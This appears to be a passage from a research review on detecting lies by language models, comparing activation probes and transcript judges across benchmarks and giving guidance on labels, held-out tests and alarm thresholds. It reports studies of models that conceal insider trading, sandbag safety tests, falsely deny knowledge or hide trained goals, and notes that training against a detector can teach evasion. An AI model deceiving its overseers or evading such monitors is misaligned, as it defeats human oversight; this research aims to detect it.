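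Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts made from short factual statements. They then tested the probes on much richer scenarios, including one in which a model conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately does badly on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUC above 0.96 on these two, which is strong transfer from such simple training examples.

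The share of lies such a probe would catch in practice is less certain. The original study reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code set this threshold using individual token scores pooled across the ordinary replies, although the probe scores a whole reply by the average of its token scores. This can make the threshold too low if the highest-scoring ordinary replies are short, because they add few tokens to the pool. With the threshold set on whole replies, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73 per cent. The error doesn't affect the AUC figures.

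Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of prompts on a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, with ten test datasets. The average AUC was 0.69, but results varied widely. The highest was 0.98, when the model had been told to convince a user of something false. The lowest was 0.37, on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when asked neutrally. An AUC of 0.37 means that the probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUC of at least 0.99 for nine of the ten datasets. Activations therefore did separate honest from deceptive replies within each dataset, though the probes may have relied on confounds rather than signs of lying.

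Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompts explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of training statements each explained less than 3 per cent. The best single pair of prompts raised the average AUC from 0.69 to 0.72, and using the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.80. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception an organisation is worried about. The figure of 0.80 is too optimistic because they chose the best pair for each dataset by its test score, but their experiments with synthetic data suggest that matching can help when the kind of lie is known in advance. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied prompts on about 30 models and found a slightly lower median balanced accuracy, 0.81 compared with 0.84.

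### Different kinds of lie in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, written by four open-weight models. Al Zami and colleagues report results for the benchmark's own probe and two of theirs. The figures below are AUCs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers.

| The lie | Benchmark's probe, layer 20 | Similar probe, layer 40 | Role-play direction, layer 40 |
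|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, as instructed | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| False answer about a fact, as instructed | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The benchmark's probe, trained on instructed pairs, did well on the first three kinds of lie, which the scenario instructs or encourages the model to tell. It failed on the next two, in which nothing tells the model to lie and it apparently does so to avoid helping with something dangerous. The last row comes from a model fine-tuned to keep a secret. (The fourth row deserves less weight, because Cooney and colleagues' automated check disagreed with about a third of the lie labels in that dataset.)

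At layer 20, the probe ranked the insider-trading lies well but ranked false denials of knowledge almost backwards. At layer 40, it ranked the false denials well but the insider-trading lies backwards. A researcher who chose the layer after seeing such results could make either kind of transfer appear to work.

Even the probe's AUC of 0.94 is only slightly better than a simple rule could achieve without access to activations. Of the 139 lies in that dataset, 125 are denials such as "I do not know the answer", compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, so calling every denial a lie would give an AUC of 0.92. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 per cent of ordinary replies, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

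Al Zami and colleagues designed their role-play direction to transfer better to new datasets. Ordinary probes trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.98 on that dataset and 0.73 on the others, while the role-play direction reached 0.92 on the same transfer test. It also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma models but did worse than them on Qwen 2.5. The researchers had added some of the roles after seeing earlier ones fail on a dataset of denials of knowledge. With that dataset left out, a probe trained on all the other datasets did about as well on Llama, with an AUC of 0.915 compared with 0.917 for the role-play direction.

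They then isolated the replies that consist of exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Because the replies are identical, a classifier that sees only the reply must have an AUC of 0.5. The role-play direction had an AUC of 0.72, no better than the best random directions, so its success on the full dataset came largely from the wording.

A different direction did better. The researchers built it by comparing the model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer. They supplied the same denial of knowledge after each question, so the difference in activations should reflect whether the model knows the answer and not how it denies knowing it.

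| Model | AUC on identical denials | Level that 97.5% of random directions stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Random directions score so high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and activations contain a lot of information about the question. Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge that the result is consistent with a direction that reflects knowledge but doesn't prove that it does. The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies. Still, these are the clearest cases of a detector separating lies from identically worded honest statements, which is impossible for a classifier that sees only those words.

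### Judges and probes on the same lies

Al Zami and colleagues report that a judge that read the transcripts was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench as a whole, but it could not detect the false denials of knowledge. Two studies from 2026 compare text and activations more directly.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks on lies that the four Liars' Bench models were instructed to tell. Some networks received only word counts from the question and the reply, some also received a summary of the reply's word probabilities, and some received activations as well. With 3,000 training examples, the average AUC was 0.90 without activations and 0.98 with activations from a single layer. The test statements were new, so the word counts probably captured how these models phrase a lie when told to tell one.

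The average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie missing from the training data, even when the networks used all the activations. The networks for Llama and Mistral fell to chance on wrong answers to hazardous questions, and adding activations made them slightly worse than using only text and word probabilities. Networks that used activations also tended to transfer slightly worse when trained on more examples. Goyal and colleagues suggest that activations contain more details specific to one kind of lie, which gives a network more to overfit.

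Cooney and colleagues compared a judge, two probes and a classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions. One probe used the familiar pairs of prompts. The other used activations at the model's answer to a follow-up question, "Did you lie?" They tested all four detectors first on answers to trivia questions, where a prompt had told or encouraged models to answer falsely, and then on their 13 models trained to deceive. The table gives medians for the same underlying models.

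| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on prompt pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Some of this drop comes from the threshold. The first probe's balanced accuracy was near chance on trained lies, but its AUC of 0.75 shows it still tended to score lies higher than honest replies. A new threshold would recover only part of the lost accuracy.

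The causes of failure also differed between detectors. When the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in a model's prompt instead of training it in, the first probe still performed at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie in either version. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained version probably came from the fine-tuning.

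The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. The researchers had kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning revealed what it believed, which gave the judge an advantage. Without such reasoning, the judge can do much worse. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma models, which are older and write no reasoning, its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60, while the probe trained on prompt pairs scored between 0.74 and 0.84. The judge could presumably see that many of the answers were wrong, but not that the model knew they were wrong. It also counted a reply as a lie only when nearly certain, which would have lowered its score.

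Fine-tuning a text-based detector doesn't fix its weakness on new kinds of lie either. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to detect lies, training it on half of their kinds of lie and testing it on the other half. Its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds it had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the original model. Combining more datasets did not help. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99. However, some of the lies were easy to detect because the transcript included an instruction to lie.

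### Cases in which transfer worked

The best transfer scores come from datasets that share a format. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject and tested them on its lies about another, and the AUC was 1.00 for all six pairs of subjects. The paper warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template, which was the same for every subject. A classifier that transfers from paid hotel reviews to paid restaurant reviews has the same weakness.

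*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Llama 3.1 70B answered questions about a fact in its prompt. Some prompts told it to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the uninstructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on other uninstructed lies and 0.98 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.89 on uninstructed ones. Uninstructed lies may make better training data because a probe can't succeed on them by detecting the instruction. But when a probe trained on instructed lies had to tell fabrications, omissions and honest replies apart, it recognised only 16 per cent of uninstructed fabrications and 39 per cent of uninstructed omissions, although it labelled nearly all the honest replies correctly. The study covers only one model. Another language model wrote all the scenarios,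 so the instructed and uninstructed sets probably have more in common than two independent collections would.

Detectors also transferred between similar kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues found that a detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters did well on cases where a model hid its skill at chess. In both, the model falsely claimed to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught such claims, and detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

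How well a detector transfers to a new dataset also depends on the model being tested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained detectors on MASK and tested them on DolusChat, the collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations that Moustafa and colleagues also used. Transfer was fairly good on Llama models, but on Qwen models a detector set to catch 90 per cent of lies also flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful replies.

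*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with probes trained on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lies, in which Llama 3.3 70B gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The average AUC on these lies was about 0.55.

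A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general direction for truth that training on a single dataset fails to find. This is more encouraging than the results on human lies, where a linear classifier trained on five merged datasets lost 13 points. But in both cases, the training data included examples of every kind of lie in the test. Moustafa and colleagues found that combining kinds of lie in training didn't help with lies missing from the training data. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never produced the best probe among the training sets they compared.

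Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 competition, tested detectors on lies their designers had not seen. Al Zami and colleagues later scored their methods on eight of its ten datasets. Their main detector, which combined the role-play and knowledge directions, had an average AUC of 0.66 and would have come 16th of 30. A plain probe trained on instructed pairs reached 0.78 and would have come fifth. The winner among detectors with access to activations used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

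### Problems shared with human lie classifiers

Most deception probes, like most classifiers of human lies, learn from instructed lies because the researcher then knows which label to apply. But a model or person that lies on request is only following instructions. On Liars' Bench, the original probe worked on lies the scenario asked for or encouraged, and failed on the rest.

Drawing each class from a single source is as serious a problem for probes as it was for the hotel reviews. With the paired prompts, every deceptive example follows one prompt and every honest example follows the other. Luikham's probes separated instructed lies from instructed honesty with 100 per cent accuracy, but they could easily do this by detecting the instruction if the activations still carry it.

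In both human and AI lie detection, a cue learned from one kind of lie can point the wrong way on another. The word "I" is a sign of lying in some human datasets and of honesty in others. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on ordinary fabrications and tested them on false denials of hazardous knowledge. Most had AUCs of about 0.14, meaning they usually scored the false denials as less deceptive than honest responses. A probe trained on part of the false-denial dataset reached about 0.95.

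### Differences that help and differences that hurt

Researchers can run a model as often as they like. Cooney and colleagues asked each trivia question twice, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying, so the speaker and the question were the same in both classes. This removes several confounds found in human data. A detector for one deployed model also doesn't need to generalize to new speakers, unlike a detector for human lies.

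But repeated runs do not add new kinds of lie, and they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The instructed lies that Goyal and colleagues used include roughly 5,200 replies per model about only 450 statements. If a detector's results on two replies about the same statement had a correlation of 0.5, those 5,200 replies would be equivalent to about 830 independent ones, by the formula applied earlier to the court clips.

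Researchers can also test what a model knows by asking it the same question neutrally, several times and in several wordings. This helps separate lies from mistakes, which is rarely possible with a hotel review or a witness. It also makes new detectors possible, such as the direction based on comparing known with unknowable questions. The advantage over human data is limited, because the DeFaBel researchers also asked people what they believed, and a model's answer to a neutral question may not show what it "believes" while playing a role.

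Detectors of AI deception can use a model's activations, which have no counterpart in text-based research on human lies. Activations help most on the kind of lie in the training data, and without them a detector can't beat chance when honest and deceptive denials are worded identically. On new kinds of lie, their effect is mixed. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token in each layer, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can fit those examples in many ways, most of which may be specific to the dataset. Outsiders can't read a model's activations if its developer keeps the weights private.

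Further training of a model can make a detector less accurate. Ying and colleagues compared versions of Llama 70B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the earlier version and 0.62 in the later one. Retraining the detector after each change does not fully solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors for each of their deceptive models, but the detectors still did badly because their training examples did not resemble the lies the models had learned to tell. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that using a detector's output to train a model can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on how the training is done. People also learn to lie better, but they do not all change at once, whereas a single update can change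 how every copy of a widely used model lies.

The comparison with people is weakest in explaining why lies should be detectable. Psychologists expected guilt, mental effort and a lack of real memories to affect a liar's words, but there is no good reason to assume that any of these applies to a language model. The lack of a consistent verbal cue among human liars is therefore not evidence that models lack a consistent internal one. Ying and colleagues' combined probe suggests that some models may have such a cue. But a probe can draw on thousands of activations, so it can fit every known dataset without finding a cue that also appears in new kinds of lie.

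## Building and testing a classifier for AI deception

The steps below are for anyone building or evaluating a classifier of AI deception. They focus more on labels and tests than on the choice between a probe and a judge, because most of the known failures come from labels and tests.

### Decide what counts as deceptive

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player does this when bluffing, because the bluff depends on what the opponent will think. They contrast it with conditioned behaviour, such as an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without any reasoning about their beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be closer to conditioned behaviour.

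Intent is hard to establish, so other researchers have chosen broader targets. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) targets knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) targets any statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The table applies the three definitions to some awkward cases.

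| What the model does | Strategic deception? | Knowing falsehood? | Contradicts default belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misconception it shares | No | No | No |
| Plays a flat-earther on request | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Translates somebody else's lie | No | No, since it asserts nothing itself | Unclear |
| Misleads with a true statement | Yes, if it means to | No | No |
| Gives Alice a wrong answer, as trained | Probably not | Only if it still believes the right one | Yes, if it normally answers correctly |
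| Denies a hidden goal | Yes, if it is protecting the goal | Yes, if it knows about the goal | Only if it admits the goal when it has no reason to hide it |

This choice affects how probes are scored on role-play. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published probes on material they had labelled honest, including sarcasm, translations of deceptive lines, and characters such as a medieval peasant who don't know that what they say is false. The probes often flagged this material as deceptive, which the researchers counted as false alarms. Von Klinski and colleagues would count a role-played medieval physician's false answers as lies, so a probe that didn't flag them would fail their test.

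Their reason is that a user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. That makes sense for a tool that warns users about false content. For a tool meant to find hidden goals, flags on harmless role-play would only be a distraction, so the builder should label such role-play honest or report it separately.

Statements the model knows are false are probably the most practical target for a detector, although this leaves out misleading true statements. As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and running the detector on its answers. A model that has misled someone with a true statement then has to admit it or say something false.

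### Establish what the model believes

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples in which they can be confident that a model believes the opposite of what it says. In one of their cases, from the benchmark MASK, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions ("I snap to attention") before saying that everything was secure. Under MASK, this would count as a lie, but it reads like fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

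Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think Gemini had come to believe the claim, in which case it was not lying. In a third case, Gemma 3 27B gave wrong answers to hazardous questions but often explained that it was doing so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do.

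Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning. This works fairly well for current models, but it labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector that passed a test using these labels might detect only deception that the model had spelled out.

Later work has made the evidence for belief more explicit. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds:

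- The transcript contains the fact that the model denies, for example in the result of a search it has just run.
- The model says something different when the researcher removes the pressure to lie and changes as little else as possible.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

The first kind takes the least work, because the same label holds for any competent model. However, a judge that reads the transcript can catch the same lies, so we can't use them to measure what access to activations adds.

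For the second kind, von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each neutral question, and Hollinsworth and colleagues required ten identical ones in one of their tests. Ten is noticeably safer, because a model that gives a particular answer only 80 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of giving it five times running and an 11 per cent chance of giving it ten times running. Even ten identical answers can't show that the model keeps the belief under pressure, which was the problem with Gemini and Qwen.

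The third kind also needs checking. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. They tested their own models with tasks that depend on the hidden belief but don't ask about it. One was to translate a user's sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78 per cent of such tasks.

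Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity that Smith and colleagues had pointed out. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that somebody already knows how to expose. Lies that nobody can expose may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

The builder also needs to settle the labels before running the classifier, because dropping labels that the classifier disagrees with inflates its score. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUC of only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths and deny it, but 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the behaviour. They suggest that without the example the model may not have believed it had this goal, so its denials would not have been lies. That is possible, but they had kept only denials that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged as lies.

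### Produce honest and deceptive examples in the same way

Honest examples should share the topic, tone and instructions of the lies. Cooney and colleagues also asked the models that hide the user's gender about the user's age and hair colour, which the models had no information about. Both kinds of question produce denials about personal details, so a classifier can't tell the lies from the honest answers just by recognising a denial.

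A builder with two deceptive models can also ask each model about the other's secret. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, and used another that invents citations.

| | Asked about promoting Bird Labs | Asked about inventing citations |
|---|---|---|
| Model that promotes Bird Labs | Denial is a lie | Denial is honest |
| Model that invents citations | Denial is honest | Denial is a lie |

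Here neither the model nor the question gives the label away. What matters is whether this model has this goal.

Using the same instructions for true and false answers matters just as much. Von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false ones from the same models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts had an AUC of 0.86. The AUC fell to 0.44 when the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

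The second test also has a confound, because a true answer disobeys the character's prompt and the model would rarely write one there. The researchers tested obedience separately by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets and comparing "(13)", which is correct but ignores the requested format, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Eight of the nine earlier probes they tested on Llama tended to rate the obedient wrong answers as more honest.

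Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It had an AUC of 0.98 on the shared-prompt test and 1.00 on the bracket test. These results are a good reason to break known confounds in the training data, but doing so doesn't protect against unknown ones. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three of the team's confound tests but had an AUC of 0.17 on the shared-prompt test.

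Another way to balance the data is to add follow-up questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues took honest and deceptive answers, added questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" and supplied both "Yes" and "No" as replies. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and the truth after an honest one, so neither the reply nor the earlier answer alone predicts the label. They estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels in the whole dataset of 163,016 transcripts are wrong. They compared the labels with another language model's verdicts to get this estimate, so it would not include any mistakes that the two share.

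### Hold out whole kinds of lie

New questions about the same kind of lie make the test too easy. *Rift* reported perfect transfer between subjects, for example, but every subject used the same template. The builder should keep entire kinds of lie, scenarios and models out of training, and use some of the held-out kinds to choose settings and others only for the final test.

One reason for this further split is that the activation-based classifiers of Goyal and colleagues tended to transfer worse as training data grew beyond about 560 examples. Their results on familiar lies kept improving, so a builder who used such lies to choose the amount of data would pick the version that transfers worse.

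Another useful test leaves lies out of the training data. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on cases where a model answers honestly and tests it on cases where the model conceals what it knows. A detector that reads the model's belief should still work on these cases, but one probe that had scored 0.985 fell to chance.

The final test report should include the worst result as well as the average. A model with one secret will lie about that secret, and a good average over other kinds of lie is little help if the classifier misses that lie. For Llama, the AUC of Goyal and colleagues' classifiers fell by 0.18 on one new kind of lie and by 0.49, to chance, on another.

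When a classifier is tested on several kinds of lie, its lowest score is partly bad luck. If its true detection rate is 80 per cent for each of ten kinds, and the test has 50 examples of each, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 71 per cent. The builder should retest the lowest-scoring kind with new examples before concluding that the classifier is worse at catching it.

### Fix the alarm threshold before the test

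Suppose a threshold chosen to flag 1 per cent of honest transcripts in the training data flags 20 per cent in a new domain. Among 100,000 honest transcripts, the classifier will raise 20,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. If there are also 100 deceptive transcripts and the classifier catches 90 of them, the share of alarms that are correct falls from about one in 12 to one in 223.

AUC can hide this completely. Suppose the scores of honest transcripts in the training data follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 per cent of them. If every score in the new domain, honest or deceptive, is 1.5 points higher, the same threshold flags about 20 per cent of honest transcripts. The AUC is unchanged because it depends only on how the deceptive transcripts rank against the honest ones, and a uniform shift preserves that ranking.

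Detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, have a similar problem. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts from a curated collection. One detector then flagged 12 to 27 per cent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training data, and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

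Resetting the threshold requires only honest examples from the new domain, which are much easier to get than lies. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with real users' prompts, the detector's false-alarm rate returned to between 3 and 5 per cent. But with the new thresholds, a simple probe caught 40 to 71 per cent of attacks, depending on the model, down from 77 to 95 per cent.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss every lie at a strict threshold. If every lie scores higher than 92 per cent of honest transcripts but lower than the other 8 per cent, the AUC is 0.92, and a threshold that flags 5 per cent of honest transcripts catches no lies. On one family of jailbreaks against Llama 3, the detector had an AUC of almost exactly 0.92 and caught 0.2 per cent of attacks. Al Zami and colleagues found that none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model, even when they fitted the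 threshold to each dataset so that it flagged 1 per cent of that dataset's honest answers.

The threshold has to be set on data not used in the final test. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1 per cent threshold for their main monitoring results on the same honest steps they used to score the probes. Those results show how well the probes can rank steps, but not whether the threshold would hold on new data.

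### Use enough independent cases

If a classifier's true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent honest transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Seeing no false alarms in 300 honest transcripts therefore rules out only rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The classifier could still raise nearly 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 honest transcripts.

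As a rough rule, if a test produces no false alarms in n cases, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n. If there are a few false alarms, the test has to be larger to establish the same bound.

| False alarms seen | Honest cases needed to rule out 1% | Honest cases needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

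These figures assume independent cases. Suppose the 300 transcripts are ten replies to each of 30 prompts, and the correlation between results on the same prompt is 0.5. By the formula used for the court clips, they are equivalent to about 55 independent cases, so a clean result puts an upper limit of only about 5 per cent on the rate. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, included several rewritten versions of the same emails. Allowing for this roughly doubled the margins of error on its false-alarm rates.

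The same arithmetic applies to missed lies. A classifier that catches 30 out of 30 could still be missing almost 10 per cent.

Lie classifiers are tested on very few kinds of lie, which limits what the results show about other kinds. A classifier that succeeds on five out of five held-out kinds could still fail on up to 45 per cent of all kinds (at 95 per cent confidence), even if the test contained thousands of transcripts. That calculation assumes that the five kinds are a random sample. Researchers actually test the kinds they know how to produce, so the real uncertainty is greater.

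### What to report, and when to stop

A reader can judge a classifier only if the report on it includes:

- the definition of deception, with the labels for honest error, role-play, repeated falsehoods and misleading true statements
- the evidence for what the model believed, and how many examples the builder discarded for lack of it
- how the builder produced the honest and deceptive examples, and an estimate of the label error
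- results for every held-out kind of lie, scenario and model, including the worst
- the threshold, the data it came from, and the false-alarm and detection rates at that threshold on new data
- the number of independent cases behind each figure
- how many versions of the classifier the builder tried, and how the builder chose among them
- the scores of simpler methods on the same test

Simpler methods can work about as well as complex probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of their eight deceptive models whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. This method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their most complex probes.

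The builder's report should also claim no more than the tests support. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has and what causes it. A high AUC shows that the classifier separated two sets of transcripts. To claim that the classifier detects an intention to deceive, the builder would have to change the supposed cause inside the model being tested and show that the deception changes as predicted.

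Before the final test, the builder should write down the conditions for abandoning the classifier, so that a disappointing result is harder to explain away. *CyberCane* used a dated log to record each experiment's success criterion, and how each outcome would be interpreted, before the experiment was run.

A builder should stop using the classifier for a task if it performs near or below chance on the kind of lie it is supposed to catch. Reversing its answers is not a safe fix, because the same cue may have the opposite meaning for the next kind of lie. The builder should also stop using it if it raises more false alarms than reviewers can handle and the threshold that fixes this misses almost all lies. If the monitored model is trained further, the builder should suspend use of the classifier until they have repeated the tests.

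Using a classifier to clear a model requires stronger evidence that it works than using it to choose transcripts for review. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal. The classifier, which flags 1 per cent of honest denials, does not flag this model's denial. If it catches 90 per cent of false denials, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 1 per cent. If it catches only 10 per cent, the chance is still about 9 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect should use the lowest detection rate among the held-out kinds in this calculation. If that rate is low, the auditor should not treat the lack of a flag as evidence of honesty.
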